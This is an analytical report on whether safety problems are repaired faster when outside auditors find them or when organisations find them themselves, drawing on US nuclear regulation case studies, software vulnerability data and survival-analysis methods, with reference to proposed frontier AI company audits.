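# How fast safety problems are fixed when outside auditors find them and when organisations report them themselves

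## What is being compared, and how the time to fix is measured

Organisations that run reactors, refineries or large software systems can learn about a safety problem from an outside inspector or auditor, from their own staff, or from a pump failure or alarm when nobody was looking for a problem. Fixing it can take a day or several years. The question is whether that time depends on who found the problem.

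Whether safety problems are fixed faster when outside auditors find them matters to anyone designing an audit, including the audits now being designed for companies that train the most capable AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with access to confidential information check these companies' safety and security claims. Their argument is largely that outsiders have good reason to doubt a company that checks its own work, which is a separate issue from how soon the company fixes what the auditors find. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research. If those people cannot explain it, work on it stops until they have fixed the problem and someone has verified the fix. *How frontier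 AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes an internal version, in which a company's own auditors report findings to management and the board and follow up on the repairs.

Anyone setting up a safety audit system has to divide money between outside and inside auditors and decide whether to treat companies more leniently when they report their own problems. Both decisions rest partly on a guess about repair times, with little evidence to support it. No published study appears to compare how long nuclear plants take to fix equally severe problems depending on who found them. Most comparisons have to use records that regulators and companies keep for other purposes, so the definitions and calculations need care.

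### Three ways a problem comes to light

An *outside-found* problem is one that a regulator, auditor, independent tester or other outsider identified first. A *self-found* problem is one that the organisation identified first through its own staff, monitoring or audits. A *self-revealed* problem is one that was revealed by a failure, alarm or accident, without anyone looking for it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, uses nearly the same split in its *Inspection Manual Chapter 0612 Issue Screening* (2026). A "licensee-identified" problem (the licensee is the company that runs the plant) is one that plant staff found through deliberate observation or a questioning attitude and entered in the plant's corrective action programme, the system for logging, ranking, assigning and tracking problems. An "NRC-identified" problem is one that inspectors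 found and plant staff did not know about or had not logged. Self-revealed problems include unplanned reactor shutdowns, obvious pipe failures and valid radiation alarms.

The categories are less distinct than their names suggest. If plant staff find a problem but misjudge it, and an inspector shows that their evaluation was inadequate, the NRC counts the problem as one it found itself. Alarms are even harder to classify. If a worker's electronic dosimeter goes off because radiation in a room is higher than expected, the NRC calls the problem self-revealed. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the industry's trade association, objects that the plant chose the device, set the alarm level and trained the worker, so the alarm is the plant's own monitoring working as intended. The objection is reasonable, but the industry has a stake in the label because it now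 affects how the regulator responds.

The definitions of these labels have also changed. In the NRC (2013) manual, "licensee-identified" covered any problem that inspectors had not found and that had not revealed itself. In the 2026 edition, that label requires some positive act by plant staff, and "self-revealed" covers the remaining problems. Differences in counts by source across those years therefore partly reflect changes in the manual.

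A self-found problem becomes *self-reported* only when the organisation tells a regulator or the public, which it may have no duty to do. An internal audit finding can go to the board and no further. The NRC requires plants to correct even minor violations, but its inspectors do not routinely write them up, and under the NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0611 Exhibit 2 Inspection Report Documentation Matrix* (2022) they record a plant's findings less fully than the inspectors' own. So anyone working from public files usually compares outside-found problems with self-reported ones. The comparison leaves out the small defects that staff noticed and repaired the same week, and those they noticed but neither reported nor repaired.

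### When the clock starts and stops

Take an invented problem, a faulty relief valve at a chemical plant, through its stages.

| Stage | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the hazard | 0 | A contractor fits the wrong spring in the valve |
| First identification | 200 | A technician notices that the valve opens late and mentions it to a colleague |
| Logging | 500 | A supervisor enters the problem in the corrective action programme |
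| Ranking | 502 | Engineers rate how serious it is |
| Interim measure | 503 | Operators lower the working pressure until the repair |
| Correction | 530 | Mechanics fit the right spring |
| Verification | 540 | An engineer who did not do the repair tests the valve |
| Closure | 560 | The plant formally records the problem as resolved |

This repair took 30 days counted from the log entry, 330 from when the technician noticed the fault, and 530 from the start of the hazard. Someone concerned mostly with danger might stop counting at the interim measure on day 503, because the valve posed less danger from then on.

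The choice of starting point affects the two sources differently. An inspector who spots a fault will normally log it almost immediately, but people inside an organisation can know about a fault for months before it is logged. Starting the clock at logging will therefore tend to make self-found problems look as if they were fixed faster than they were. Under the NRC's definitions, a fault like this would have counted as outside-found if an inspector had come across it at a reactor on day 499, before anyone logged it. A clock started at the inspector's visit would then have left out the 299 days in which staff already knew about the fault.

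In software, too, the time from report to fix can leave out a long earlier period. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020) describes a flaw that one project fixed within 5 days of opening a report, although a public database had listed it about a year earlier. *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) puts the median time from report to fix at about 87 days for two large open-source projects. It compares this with an earlier estimate of 200 days from the introduction of a bug to its repair, which suggests that finding the bug takes roughly another 100 days. Finding bugs faster shortens that earlier period, so the gain doesn't appear in report-to-fix figures.

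It is also hard to decide when a problem counts as fixed, because a correction may not work. Apache's first fix for the Log4j flaw in December 2021 left some configurations exposed, and it released another about three days later (Heng, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures*). *SoK*, a preprint on software flaws and AI (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw fully. The reliability of a closure date therefore depends on how the fix was checked. The NRC once defined a closed item as one that the inspector "concludes has been satisfactorily addressed", which makes closure depend on an outsider's judgement. Many organisations close their own items without outside confirmation. If problems found by outsiders wait for an inspector to return while self-found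 ones do not, the outside-found group will appear to close more slowly even when the repairs took equally long.

The rules seldom specify any of this. The NRC's *§ 72.172 Corrective action*, which covers spent fuel storage, requires companies to ensure that problems are "promptly identified and corrected", but it sets no number of days.

### Hard problems and who finds them

Suppose hard problems take 200 days to fix and easy ones take 20, whoever finds them. Suppose also that 80% of outside-found problems are hard, against 20% of self-found ones. The averages are then:

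- Outside-found: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 20 = 164 days
- Self-found: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 20 = 56 days

The source has no effect on the time to fix. The 108-day gap is a *selection effect*, which comes entirely from the different mix of problems in each group. The share of hard problems differs by 0.6 between the groups, and hard problems take 180 days longer to fix than the others, which gives 0.6 × 180 = 108 days.

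The mix of hard and easy problems can also hide a real effect. Suppose outside discovery halves the repair time, so that hard problems found by outsiders take 100 days to fix and easy ones take 10. The average for outside-found problems falls to 82 days, which is still 26 days longer than the self-found average of 56. A manager comparing the two averages would wrongly conclude that outside audits slow repairs down.

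The timing of audits gives a reason to expect something like this mix. An auditor who visits once a year, in December, will not see a fault that arose in February and was fixed in March, so long-lived faults make up more of what the auditor sees. Statisticians call this late entry or left truncation. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) reports a simulation of medical records in which 42.4% of cases had ended before observation began. Analysts who ignore the missing cases overestimate how long the typical case lasts. The mix could also run the other way, because an auditor with two days on site may catch missing signatures while resident engineers catch the subtle faults. The difference in mix is itself well documented. In browsers, for example, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) finds that outside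 and inside finders report different types of flaw.

A study that matches problems on severity alone could still compare hard fixes with easy ones, because severity measures how bad a problem is and is a poor guide to how hard it is to fix. A wrongly set valve can be very dangerous and take ten minutes to fix. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), on flaws in smartphone chipsets, found no meaningful correlation between severity and patching time, and Heng and colleagues found only very weak correlations between severity and the events in a flaw's history.

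Figures from live programmes have the same weakness. Lbath and colleagues compiled the share of reported software flaws that owners fixed, grouped by how the reports reached them. The share was 71% within 90 days for automatic testing built into the owner's own workflow, 58% to 94% for selected reports that outsiders sent to maintainers, and 5% to 26% for reports that outsiders sent in bulk. The programmes also differ in their targets, in the validity and severity of the reports, and in how long owners have had to respond, and Lbath and colleagues warn that the route alone cannot explain the differences in the share fixed.

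Heng and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison by source. Among 312 flaws in Java software, they compared 42 in which a user had notified the vendor with 270 in which none had. The mean time was 104.0 days with notification and 98.4 without, while the median was 60.7 days with notification and 73.3 without. User reports look slower by the mean and faster by the median because a few very long cases pull up the mean. Heng and colleagues favour the faster reading, but the study is weak evidence for either direction, because it measures the time taken to update the public record of a flaw rather than to repair it, and the 270 may include flaws that outsiders found but nobody documented as outside finds.

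### Problems that are still open

If an organisation closes six of ten problems after 30 days each and the other four are still open at 400 days, the average time to close is 30 days. That average leaves out the four problems that have lasted longest. Counting them at 400 days each raises the average to 178 days, and it keeps rising while they stay open.

The Cyentia Institute's *Survival in Application Security* warns against averaging only the closed findings. In its data on application flaws, closed findings had a median age of 59 days, while those still open had a median age of 181 days. Cobalt's *half life tells the whole remediation story* reports that organisations never fixed 52% of the findings from its penetration tests, in which outside testers attack a client's systems by agreement. Cobalt sells these tests, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but a share anywhere near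 that size makes an average of closed findings close to useless.

One simple solution is to choose a cutoff and calculate the share of *all* problems that the organisation had repaired by then. For the ten problems, the share at 90 days is 60%. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* uses this measure for chipset flaws that outside researchers reported. Samsung had patched 46.9% within 90 days, and Qualcomm had patched 19.9%.

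The measure breaks down when some problems are too recent to have reached the date. Change the example so that the organisation logged two of the four open problems only 20 days ago. Nobody yet knows whether they will outlast day 30. Throwing them out wastes what is known about them, and scoring them as open on day 30 is a guess. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a trial or outlive it, keeps each case in the count for as long as someone has watched it and then takes it out. (The cases that leave unfinished are "censored".) In the changed example, eight problems are under watch on day 30 and six of them close, so the estimated share still open afterwards is 2 in 8, or 25%. If one of the remaining two closed on day 100, the estimate would fall to 25% × ½ = 12.5%. The general rule, known as the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is

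S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one bracket for each day up to *t* on which a fix occurred. Here *d* is the number of problems fixed on that day, *n* is the number open and under watch just before, and *S(t)* is the estimated share still open after *t* days.

The result, plotted against time, is a staircase that goes down with every fix. A researcher can draw one for problems found by outsiders and another for problems organisations find themselves. The median time to fix is the day on which a staircase crosses 50%. Dudley, Wickham and Coombs (2016) point out in *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* that the mean can't be computed while some cases remain open, because nobody knows when those cases will end. Accounting for open cases is useful even when most cases do close. In a simulation by Alligon and colleagues with 31% of cases unfinished, the true median was 25. The method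 gave 25.09, while dropping the unfinished cases gave 22.06.

The method assumes that cases that leave the count early had the same prospects as those that stay. Repair records can easily violate that assumption. A company may scrap the faulty machine or declare that it accepts the risk, and then no fix will come. Alligon and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where researchers who treated patients who had died as unfinished cases estimated the five-year risk of relapse after a transplant at 0.515, when the correct figure was 0.316. In nuclear inspection, the NRC's 2026 manual allows it to stop pursuing an ambiguous issue that would rate as very low in significance anyway, without establishing whether there was anything to fix. Such issues come from inspectors, so miscounting them would distort the outside-found group in particular.

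### Reasons to expect outside findings to move faster, or slower

Deadlines are the most obvious reason for fast fixes. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, gives them 120 days to fix a flaw. In a sample of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time for fixed cases stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This suggests that vendors work to the deadline, though the figures cover only the flaws they fixed, and some vendors might have finished sooner without a deadline. If deadlines drive the speed, organisations should fix problems they find themselves just as fast when given the same deadline.

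Penalties may work the same way. A fine does, and so does the halt to research in the scheme of Bodkin and colleagues, where delay costs the team its own progress. Publicity is a separate pressure, since an outsider can often publish, and here the distinction between self-found and self-reported problems becomes useful. If being seen is what speeds repairs, self-reported problems should move faster than self-found ones that stayed in the building. (Economic models of self-reporting add a complication: regulators may have to offer lower penalties to get the report at all.)

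On the other hand, a company can dispute whether a problem reported by outsiders exists, how serious it is and whether any rule covers it, and Bodkin and colleagues give developers a right of appeal. Such disputes should lengthen the time between the report and the start of work, but not the repair itself. Outsiders also know less about the site. A technician who finds a sticking valve may know which spring to order, whereas an inspector may be able to describe only the symptom, leaving staff to trace the cause. Problems found by outsiders may also be harder to fix, in which case the gap should disappear when problems of similar difficulty are compared.

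Shorter repair times for problems found by outside auditors could also be misleading. Repair crews are limited, so if an auditor's findings carry deadlines and the staff's own findings do not, managers may move workers from the staff's findings to the auditor's. The auditor's findings will then be fixed sooner, but the plant as a whole will be no safer. Detecting this requires repair times for both groups, before and after the audit, including problems that have not yet been fixed.

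## American reactors where known problems stayed unrepaired

During the 1990s some American reactors ran for years with faults that both the plant staff and the regulator, the NRC, knew about. Official inquiries into the Salem, Millstone and Cooper plants, and later into Davis-Besse in Ohio, recorded enough dates to show at which stage the delays occurred. A fault can stay unrepaired because nobody understands its significance, because people who do understand it put off acting, or because the repair itself is slow. An average repair time combines these delays, even though they have different remedies.

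### Salem, Millstone and Cooper

The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) audits federal agencies for Congress. Two senators asked it why some nuclear plants had declined so badly under the supervision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) covers Salem in New Jersey, Millstone in Connecticut and Cooper in Nebraska. GAO picked these plants because they were among the worst. All three had shut down over safety problems and needed the NRC's permission to restart. The sample leaves out plants that fixed problems quickly, so it can't show how common long delays were.

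| Plant | Problem | Who found it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salem | Valve that would not open automatically | Workers, January 1995 | 132 days, until the owner shut the reactor |
| Salem | Failed ventilation fan | Nobody had to look: it broke, December 1994 | Still broken 151 days later, when a second fan failed |
| Salem | An item on the NRC's follow-up list | Unclear; on the list from 1989 | About 6 years, to the 1995 shutdown |
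| Millstone | Leaking high-pressure valve | Workers, May 1993 | 74 days and about 30 failed repairs |
| Cooper | Untested system for containing radioactivity | NRC, 1994 | 20 years |
| Cooper | Faulty air filtering for the control room | Plant staff, April 1994 | Nearly 5 years |

The long times at Cooper are mostly delays in recognising faults, so almost none of that time counts as time to fix if it is measured from identification. The containment fault dated from the plant's first start-up in 1974, and when someone finally ran the required test, the leak rate was three times the legal limit. Staff had earlier got passing results on control room tests by manipulating the air pressure in neighbouring buildings. NRC officials told GAO that their inspectors could have found Cooper's faults, but they had considered it an above-average plant and rarely sent special inspections.

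Salem's valve is a different case. Workers saw the fault on the first day and then wrongly decided that the valve was working, because they could open it by hand. The operating rules gave them three days to repair it and then 12 hours to shut down. They did neither, and they didn't tell the NRC. (GAO puts the delay at 128 days, apparently counting from the end of that allowance.)

Staff at Millstone noticed the leak and started work on it promptly, but a proper repair meant shutting down the reactor. Managers kept trying to avoid that until the repeated repair attempts damaged the valve and forced a shutdown anyway. NRC inspectors knew about the attempts. Their senior inspector on site recommended a shutdown, but regional managers overruled him because they saw no regulatory basis for one. The NRC later fined the owner $237,500, which was less than the $249,000 to $310,000 that the agency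 estimated an idle reactor cost its owner each day.

After the owner of the Salem plant shut both reactors in mid-1995, the NRC listed 43 technical problems that it wanted fixed before a restart. It had known about 38 of them while the plant was running. Two had persisted for six to seven years, and one had come up in three separate inspection reports. GAO doesn't usually say who first found these problems, so they can't all be counted as found by outsiders. But the NRC's knowledge of them had not been enough to get them fixed. By then the amount of work was a difficulty too, since the owner had listed about 31,000 jobs that it wanted to finish before restarting.

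### Why the NRC waited

According to GAO, the NRC reasoned that a plant could be safe with some of its safety systems not working, because reactors have several that overlap. The NRC also had no precise definition of a safe plant, and several inspectors told GAO they could not easily tell safe plants from unsafe ones. The NRC therefore struggled to justify tough action at any given time unless a fault posed an obvious danger.

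Much of the remaining delay came from promises of improvement. When inspectors complained, managers would announce a new plan or a reorganisation, and the NRC would wait to see whether it worked. The NRC's own inspector general found that at Millstone each wait could last "a year or two". Salem produced so many action plans that it once set up a team to work out why the earlier ones had failed. Each new plan in effect restarted the NRC's wait without bringing the valves and pumps any closer to being repaired.

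The NRC was slow to impose formal penalties. It fined Salem well into the plant's decline, and it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. GAO thought refusing permission to restart was the one sanction that worked well on old problems, but the NRC could use it only after the owner had shut the plant.

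According to GAO, the NRC accepted in its reply that safety margins had fallen at the three plants but maintained that the remaining margin was adequate and that the faults had not justified a shutdown. It agreed with the "basic thrust" of the recommendations. The NRC criticised Millstone more directly a year later, when its *Fiscal Year 1999 Authorization for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998) named "overall inadequate corrective action processes" among the plant's fundamental problems.

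The operators mostly admitted their failings. Salem's owner agreed in 1994 that it was bad at finding the root causes of problems. Cooper's self-assessment blamed management for weak standards and for failing to direct critical self-assessments. Millstone's owner said that putting too much emphasis on containing costs was a main cause of its poor performance in 1990 and 1991. The companies made these admissions under regulatory pressure and wanted to run their reactors again, so some contrition was to be expected. However, a consultant's report of December 1996 reached a similar view of Millstone and found that its bonus schemes put too much weight on cost and production.

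### No record of when repairs were due

The NRC could have pressed harder if it had known which repairs were late, but its headquarters had lacked that information for at least a decade. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), inspectors found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986. The regional offices might know what had happened to them, but headquarters did not routinely collect that information. GAO asked for a yearly report on the corrections that utilities had planned or made at every operating plant.

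Ten years later, GAO went further and asked that inspection reports for all plants record the operator's progress on each identified problem, the expected completion date, and what the NRC would do if the operator missed it. GAO also wanted the NRC to state the range of penalties in advance, from fines to forced shutdown, and to assess the competence of plant managers in every inspection.

GAO now lists the recommendation on timetables as "Closed – Implemented", though the accompanying note describes narrower action. The NRC gave inspectors more guidance on judging what a plant had done rather than what it planned to do, and began developing better ways to track operators' commitments. It chose to check a sample of problems periodically, including some found by inspectors and some by the plants themselves, rather than track the status of all corrective actions. It refused to announce penalties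 in advance and rejected outright the idea of assessing managers.

Sampling is defensible for an agency with two resident inspectors at a typical site and thousands of open items, and it may catch most bad habits. But without dates for the items outside the sample, it can't show whether repairs are speeding up, or whether problems found by inspectors are fixed faster than those the plant finds itself. A dated record of every correction would have allowed that comparison.

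The NRC's record on repairs looked better than it was because the agency called a safety issue common to many plants "resolved" once it had approved a solution, even though plants might not yet have installed it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the campaigning watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority improvements that were still missing across at least 62 plants, some of them "resolved" as early as 1978. POGO was an adversary of the agency, but it was right to distinguish approved solutions from installed ones, and GAO had described the NRC's use of "resolved" in the same way in 1987.

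### Davis-Besse, 1998 to 2002

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor, in which boric acid dissolved in the cooling water helps to control the nuclear reaction. The steel lid of its reactor vessel was more than six inches thick, and 69 vertical tubes, called nozzles, passed through it. If a nozzle cracks, the water can leak on to the lid, and under some conditions the boric acid corrodes the steel quickly.

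The dates below come from GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (September 2002).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Over a decade to 2002 | The plant postpones a modification that would make the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of its cost |
| Mid-1998 | Unexplained coolant leakage rises from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 |
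| Late 1998 to May 2001 | Staff clean boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times |
| 1999 | The NRC cites the plant after boric acid corrodes bolts on a valve |
| April 2000 | During refuelling, staff photograph rust-coloured deposits on the lid and do not finish cleaning it |
| Spring 2001 | Staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina find dangerous nozzle cracks |
| August 2001 | NRC Bulletin 2001-01 asks similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they can wait |
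| September 2001 | The owner, FirstEnergy, proposes April 2002 |
| November 2001 | The NRC prepares an order to shut the reactor by 31 December |
| December 2001 | The NRC accepts a shutdown by 16 February 2002 |
| 5 March 2002 | Staff find a cavity through the full thickness of the steel (GAO gives 7 March) |
| March 2004 | The NRC allows the plant to restart |

Only a thin steel liner, not designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the coolant in. NRC investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

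It took most of those years to recognise the problem. Deposits, rust and leakage had all been recorded, but each had a plausible harmless explanation. A faulty relief valve accounted for much of the leakage in 1998. After the plant repaired it in 1999, the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute. This was still at least two and a half times the old level, but it was below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon a minute, and nobody investigated the increase. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked just 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Cleaning the air coolers became routine maintenance, and NRC inspectors described the rust in the air filters as a "distraction to plant personnel".

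FirstEnergy said it had shown one of the two resident inspectors the photographs from April 2000. He did not remember them, and told investigators he would not have thought the deposits important anyway. The other inspector said that if he had read the report, he would have assumed the plant would clean the lid before restarting. Work orders and later plant reports wrongly recorded that it had done so. The openings for inspection and cleaning were only five inches by seven, and the amount of cleaning depended on the restart schedule. Delaying the modification therefore made the damage harder to notice.

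The NRC could have investigated further after corroded bolts were found in 1999. FirstEnergy agreed to improve its programme for controlling boric acid, and NRC inspectors judged its completed and planned actions adequate, but they never returned to inspect the planned ones.

The NRC took from August to December 2001 to decide whether to order Davis-Besse to shut down. Its staff concluded in September that the plant failed four of the five safety principles they were applying. By the end of November, every other reactor from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager had agreed that cracks and leakage at Davis-Besse were likely. But the agency believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breaking the leakage rule, and nobody could get that proof while the reactor was running. It instead drafted an order on the weaker ground that a hazard might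 exist.

The day after the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order, the company offered to lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling, and bring its refuelling shutdown forward from 31 March. One NRC official called these interim measures "window dressing". NRC staff thought only assigning the operator would reduce the risk much, and the agency later learned that the operator would have had other duties as well.

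A risk calculation also carried weight, though officials disagree about how much. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failure that would drain coolant at 2 × 10⁻² a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at 2.7 × 10⁻³. Multiplied together, they give the added risk of core damage:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.

Under the guidance the NRC was borrowing, it would not normally approve a change that raised the risk by 1 in 100,000 a year or more, and the estimate was more than five times that limit. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC put the risk at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the level that another of its guides allowed for relaxing a plant's operating rules. Officials answered that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. GAO's consultants thought the true risk was higher, because the calculation had left out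 corrosion of the lid.

The compromise added 47 days of operation. In 2004 the NRC estimated, with many caveats, that the lid as it stood on 16 February 2002 might have lasted another 2 to 13 months. Operating until FirstEnergy's original date of 31 March would have used six weeks of that time.

The repair took two years and cost about $640 million, including the costs of the shutdown. The work included replacing the reactor lid and the plant's management, and reforming the programmes that should have caught the leak, so the two years are a poor measure of how long it takes to repair a lid. In February 2004 the NRC still doubted that the changes in the plant's attitude to safety would last.

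In 2001, FirstEnergy maintained that the reactor was safe to run until its planned refuelling. It later named human error and management failure among the causes. GAO did not examine the company's role because federal investigators were already doing so. The NRC complained that GAO's report lacked balance and failed to acknowledge how heavily the NRC must rely on plants for complete and accurate information. It also insisted that its guidance on shutdowns was sufficient.

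The NRC's own task force judged the event preventable and blamed the NRC for not putting together information it already had. Paperiello (2002), in *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report*, accepted all but two of the task force's recommendations. By March 2004, about 18 months after the task force reported, the NRC had carried out 21 of the 51 actions that GAO was counting. One action that still had no completion date was to improve checks on what plants do after the NRC warns them about a hazard.

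### Whether the source explains the delay

Davis-Besse is hard to classify as either an outside finding or a self-report. Oconee's staff found the cracks that led to the bulletin, the NRC used the bulletin to press for an inspection, and FirstEnergy's staff carried it out. They were looking for cracked nozzles and found the cavity when a nozzle tipped sideways after a repair. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary, describes the discovery as happening "by chance". The years of delay came before anyone had found the cavity, and neither the plant nor the NRC had followed up the signs of it.

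Millstone allows a rough comparison within one organisation. A 1996 NRC inspection found that the plant's internal quality audits and third-party reviews were both generally good at identifying weaknesses, but that management often responded to both slowly and incompletely. This suggests that outside discovery alone did not greatly speed up repairs, although the inspectors did not time the repairs and could have missed a modest difference.

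Cooper gives some evidence the other way. In 1992 NRC inspectors reported that Cooper's managers were not looking for problems and were working only on those the NRC identified. Inspectors' findings may well have got quicker attention there, but that did not make the plant safe. Two years later it shut down over faults that had existed since 1974.

Production pressure fits more of the record. It could explain the Millstone valve, the postponed modification at Davis-Besse and the unfinished cleaning of the lid. It may also have affected the regulator. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown largely drove the decision of December 2001. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found no documents that settled the matter. But every plant owner loses money when a reactor stands idle, and most of them did not end up like Millstone, so something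 else must separate the bad plants from the rest. The quality of their repair systems is a plausible candidate. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) found that plants that performed poorly between 2001 and 2005 also tended to have weak programmes for identifying and resolving problems. This is only an association, and the causes could run in both directions.

The strongest evidence that repair speed does not depend simply on who found the problem is what happened once the reactors stopped. The NRC had known about 38 problems at Salem while the plant was running, some of them for years. The 1995 shutdown did not change who had found them, but it meant the owner could no longer sell power until it had dealt with them. Some repairs are also easier with the reactor off, so lost sales may not be the only reason the owner acted.

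Even under this pressure, someone had to check that the work was done. At Cooper, the NRC relied on the operator's plans, promises and monitoring of its own progress, and let the reactor restart in 1995. A later NRC audit found that many of the promised corrections had not been made. The agency was stricter with Millstone. In August 1996 it ordered the owner to hire a third party to verify its corrective work (NRC, 1997). Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, complained in *Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists* that both Salem reactors restarted with numerous fire-protection deficiencies uncorrected, and that the NRC was content to leave them for several more years because the owner had interim measures in place.

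## How the American nuclear regulator treats problems by who found them

In 2000, three years after GAO's report on Salem, Millstone and Cooper, the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process to oversee operating reactors. NRC inspectors label each finding by who identified it, and since 2026 that label has affected how much extra inspection a plant gets. The public records give the labels but not the repair dates, so they don't show whether plants fix problems found by outsiders faster than those they find themselves.

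### From a finding to extra inspections

Under the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), an inspector first checks whether the plant broke a requirement or one of its own standards, and whether it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the lapse. If both are true and the lapse is more than minor, it becomes a *finding* and gets a colour. Green means very low safety significance, and white, yellow and red are increasingly serious.

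Findings above green are rare. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045, 2025) reports 84 in the ten years to 2024. In it, the staff asked the agency's commissioners to approve the changes that followed in 2026.

The NRC enters the colours in a table called the Action Matrix, along with statistics on each plant's performance. It uses the plant's column in the table to decide how much inspection to add to the routine programme.

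| Column | What put a plant there before 2026 | What puts it there now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing above green | Nothing above green |
| 2 | One or two whites in the same area of performance | Any number of whites |
| 3 | Three or more whites in the same area, or one yellow | One yellow |
| 4 | More than one yellow, or one red | More than one yellow, or one red |

A plant in Column 2 gets a supplemental inspection. A plant in Column 3 gets a larger one, in which inspectors also independently assess whether the plant's safety culture contributed to the problem. The NRC bills plants for inspectors' time, so moving to a higher column costs the owner money. When the staff wrote their paper, only two plants had entered Column 3 since 2016, and none since 2015 had done so by accumulating white findings.

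### One repair system for every source

A plant uses the same corrective action programme to fix a problem whether an inspector or a technician found it or a burst pipe revealed it. When inspectors notice a fault, they check that the plant has already logged it or does so now. Under the NRC's Inspection Procedure 71152, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), they then expect the plant to rank the problem by its significance, so on paper its source does not affect its priority.

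Some repairs also have fixed deadlines, regardless of who found the fault. Salem's operators had three days to repair their valve, and would have had the same deadline if an inspector had found the fault. Any effect of who found the fault is therefore more likely to appear in slower work, such as finding out why a valve failed or checking other valves for the same weakness.

Inspectors check the corrective action programme by sampling it. They look at how the plant handles problems during routine inspections, and they review trends twice a year. Each year they also study seven to nine problems in depth, with a budget of 90 to 110 hours per site, or roughly 12 or 13 hours per problem. Every three years a team, generally of two people, spends 64 to 81 hours judging the programme as a whole. (The team used to come every two years. The commissioners refused to lengthen the interval in 2023, but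 the edition of the procedure that took effect on 1 September 2026 has the longer one.)

The samples can include problems that staff found, problems that inspectors found, and concerns that employees raised confidentially. For some problems that develop slowly, such as build-ups of boric acid, the team looks back at least five years, a lesson the NRC took from Davis-Besse.

The NRC doesn't set a fixed number of days here either. Inspectors check whether the plant scheduled and finished the work as soon as the problem's significance required, and whether the work corrected the original problem. If the plant postponed a job, they check whether anyone assessed the delay and arranged an interim measure.

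A single late repair will rarely count against a plant. Most of the NRC's examples of poor timeliness involve repeated delays that led to repeated equipment failures or left an unnecessary risk in place. The main exception is a serious problem that comes back because the plant was slow to prevent it.

Inspectors deliberately sample the riskier or more revealing problems, so even a complete set of dates for those problems would not give a typical repair time.

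### One white finding, found twice

V.C. Summer, a reactor in South Carolina, has an emergency feedwater pump driven by a steam turbine. The plant had neglected preventive maintenance on part of the turbine's speed control since 2017, according to *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*, a news item reposted on the NukeWorker forum. The mechanism stuck, and during a test in 2025 the turbine ran too fast and shut itself off. The NRC rated the lapse white, which put the plant in Column 2.

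The NRC normally treats a failed test of this kind as self-revealed. Before the test, an inspector could have seen that the maintenance records stop in 2017, or an engineer walking round the plant could have noticed the stiff mechanism and logged it. In either case, mechanics would free the mechanism, the plant would have to work out why nobody scheduled the maintenance, and the NRC would rate the lapse white.

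Before 2026, the consequences were the same whether the NRC or the plant found the problem. The finding counted in the Action Matrix, the plant moved to Column 2, and a supplemental inspection followed. Under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2021), inspectors checked that the plant understood the problem's root causes and extent, and reviewed the completed corrections. The NRC did give plants some credit for finding their own problems, but typically only for green findings.

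The commissioners changed this on 26 January 2026. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a white finding that the plant identified itself no longer counts in the matrix. Inspectors still have to follow it up before closing it, but they now do so as one of the year's in-depth samples, which the staff had acknowledged involves less effort than a supplemental inspection. They are still supposed to use the supplemental procedure as a guide and to challenge the plant's explanation of the causes.

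| How the stiff mechanism comes to light | Before 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector notices it | Column 2 and a supplemental inspection | Column 2 and a supplemental inspection |
| A plant engineer notices it and logs it | Column 2 and a supplemental inspection | No effect on the column; follow-up as an in-depth sample |
| An engineer logs it as harmless, and an inspector shows that it is not | Column 2 and a supplemental inspection | Column 2 and a supplemental inspection |
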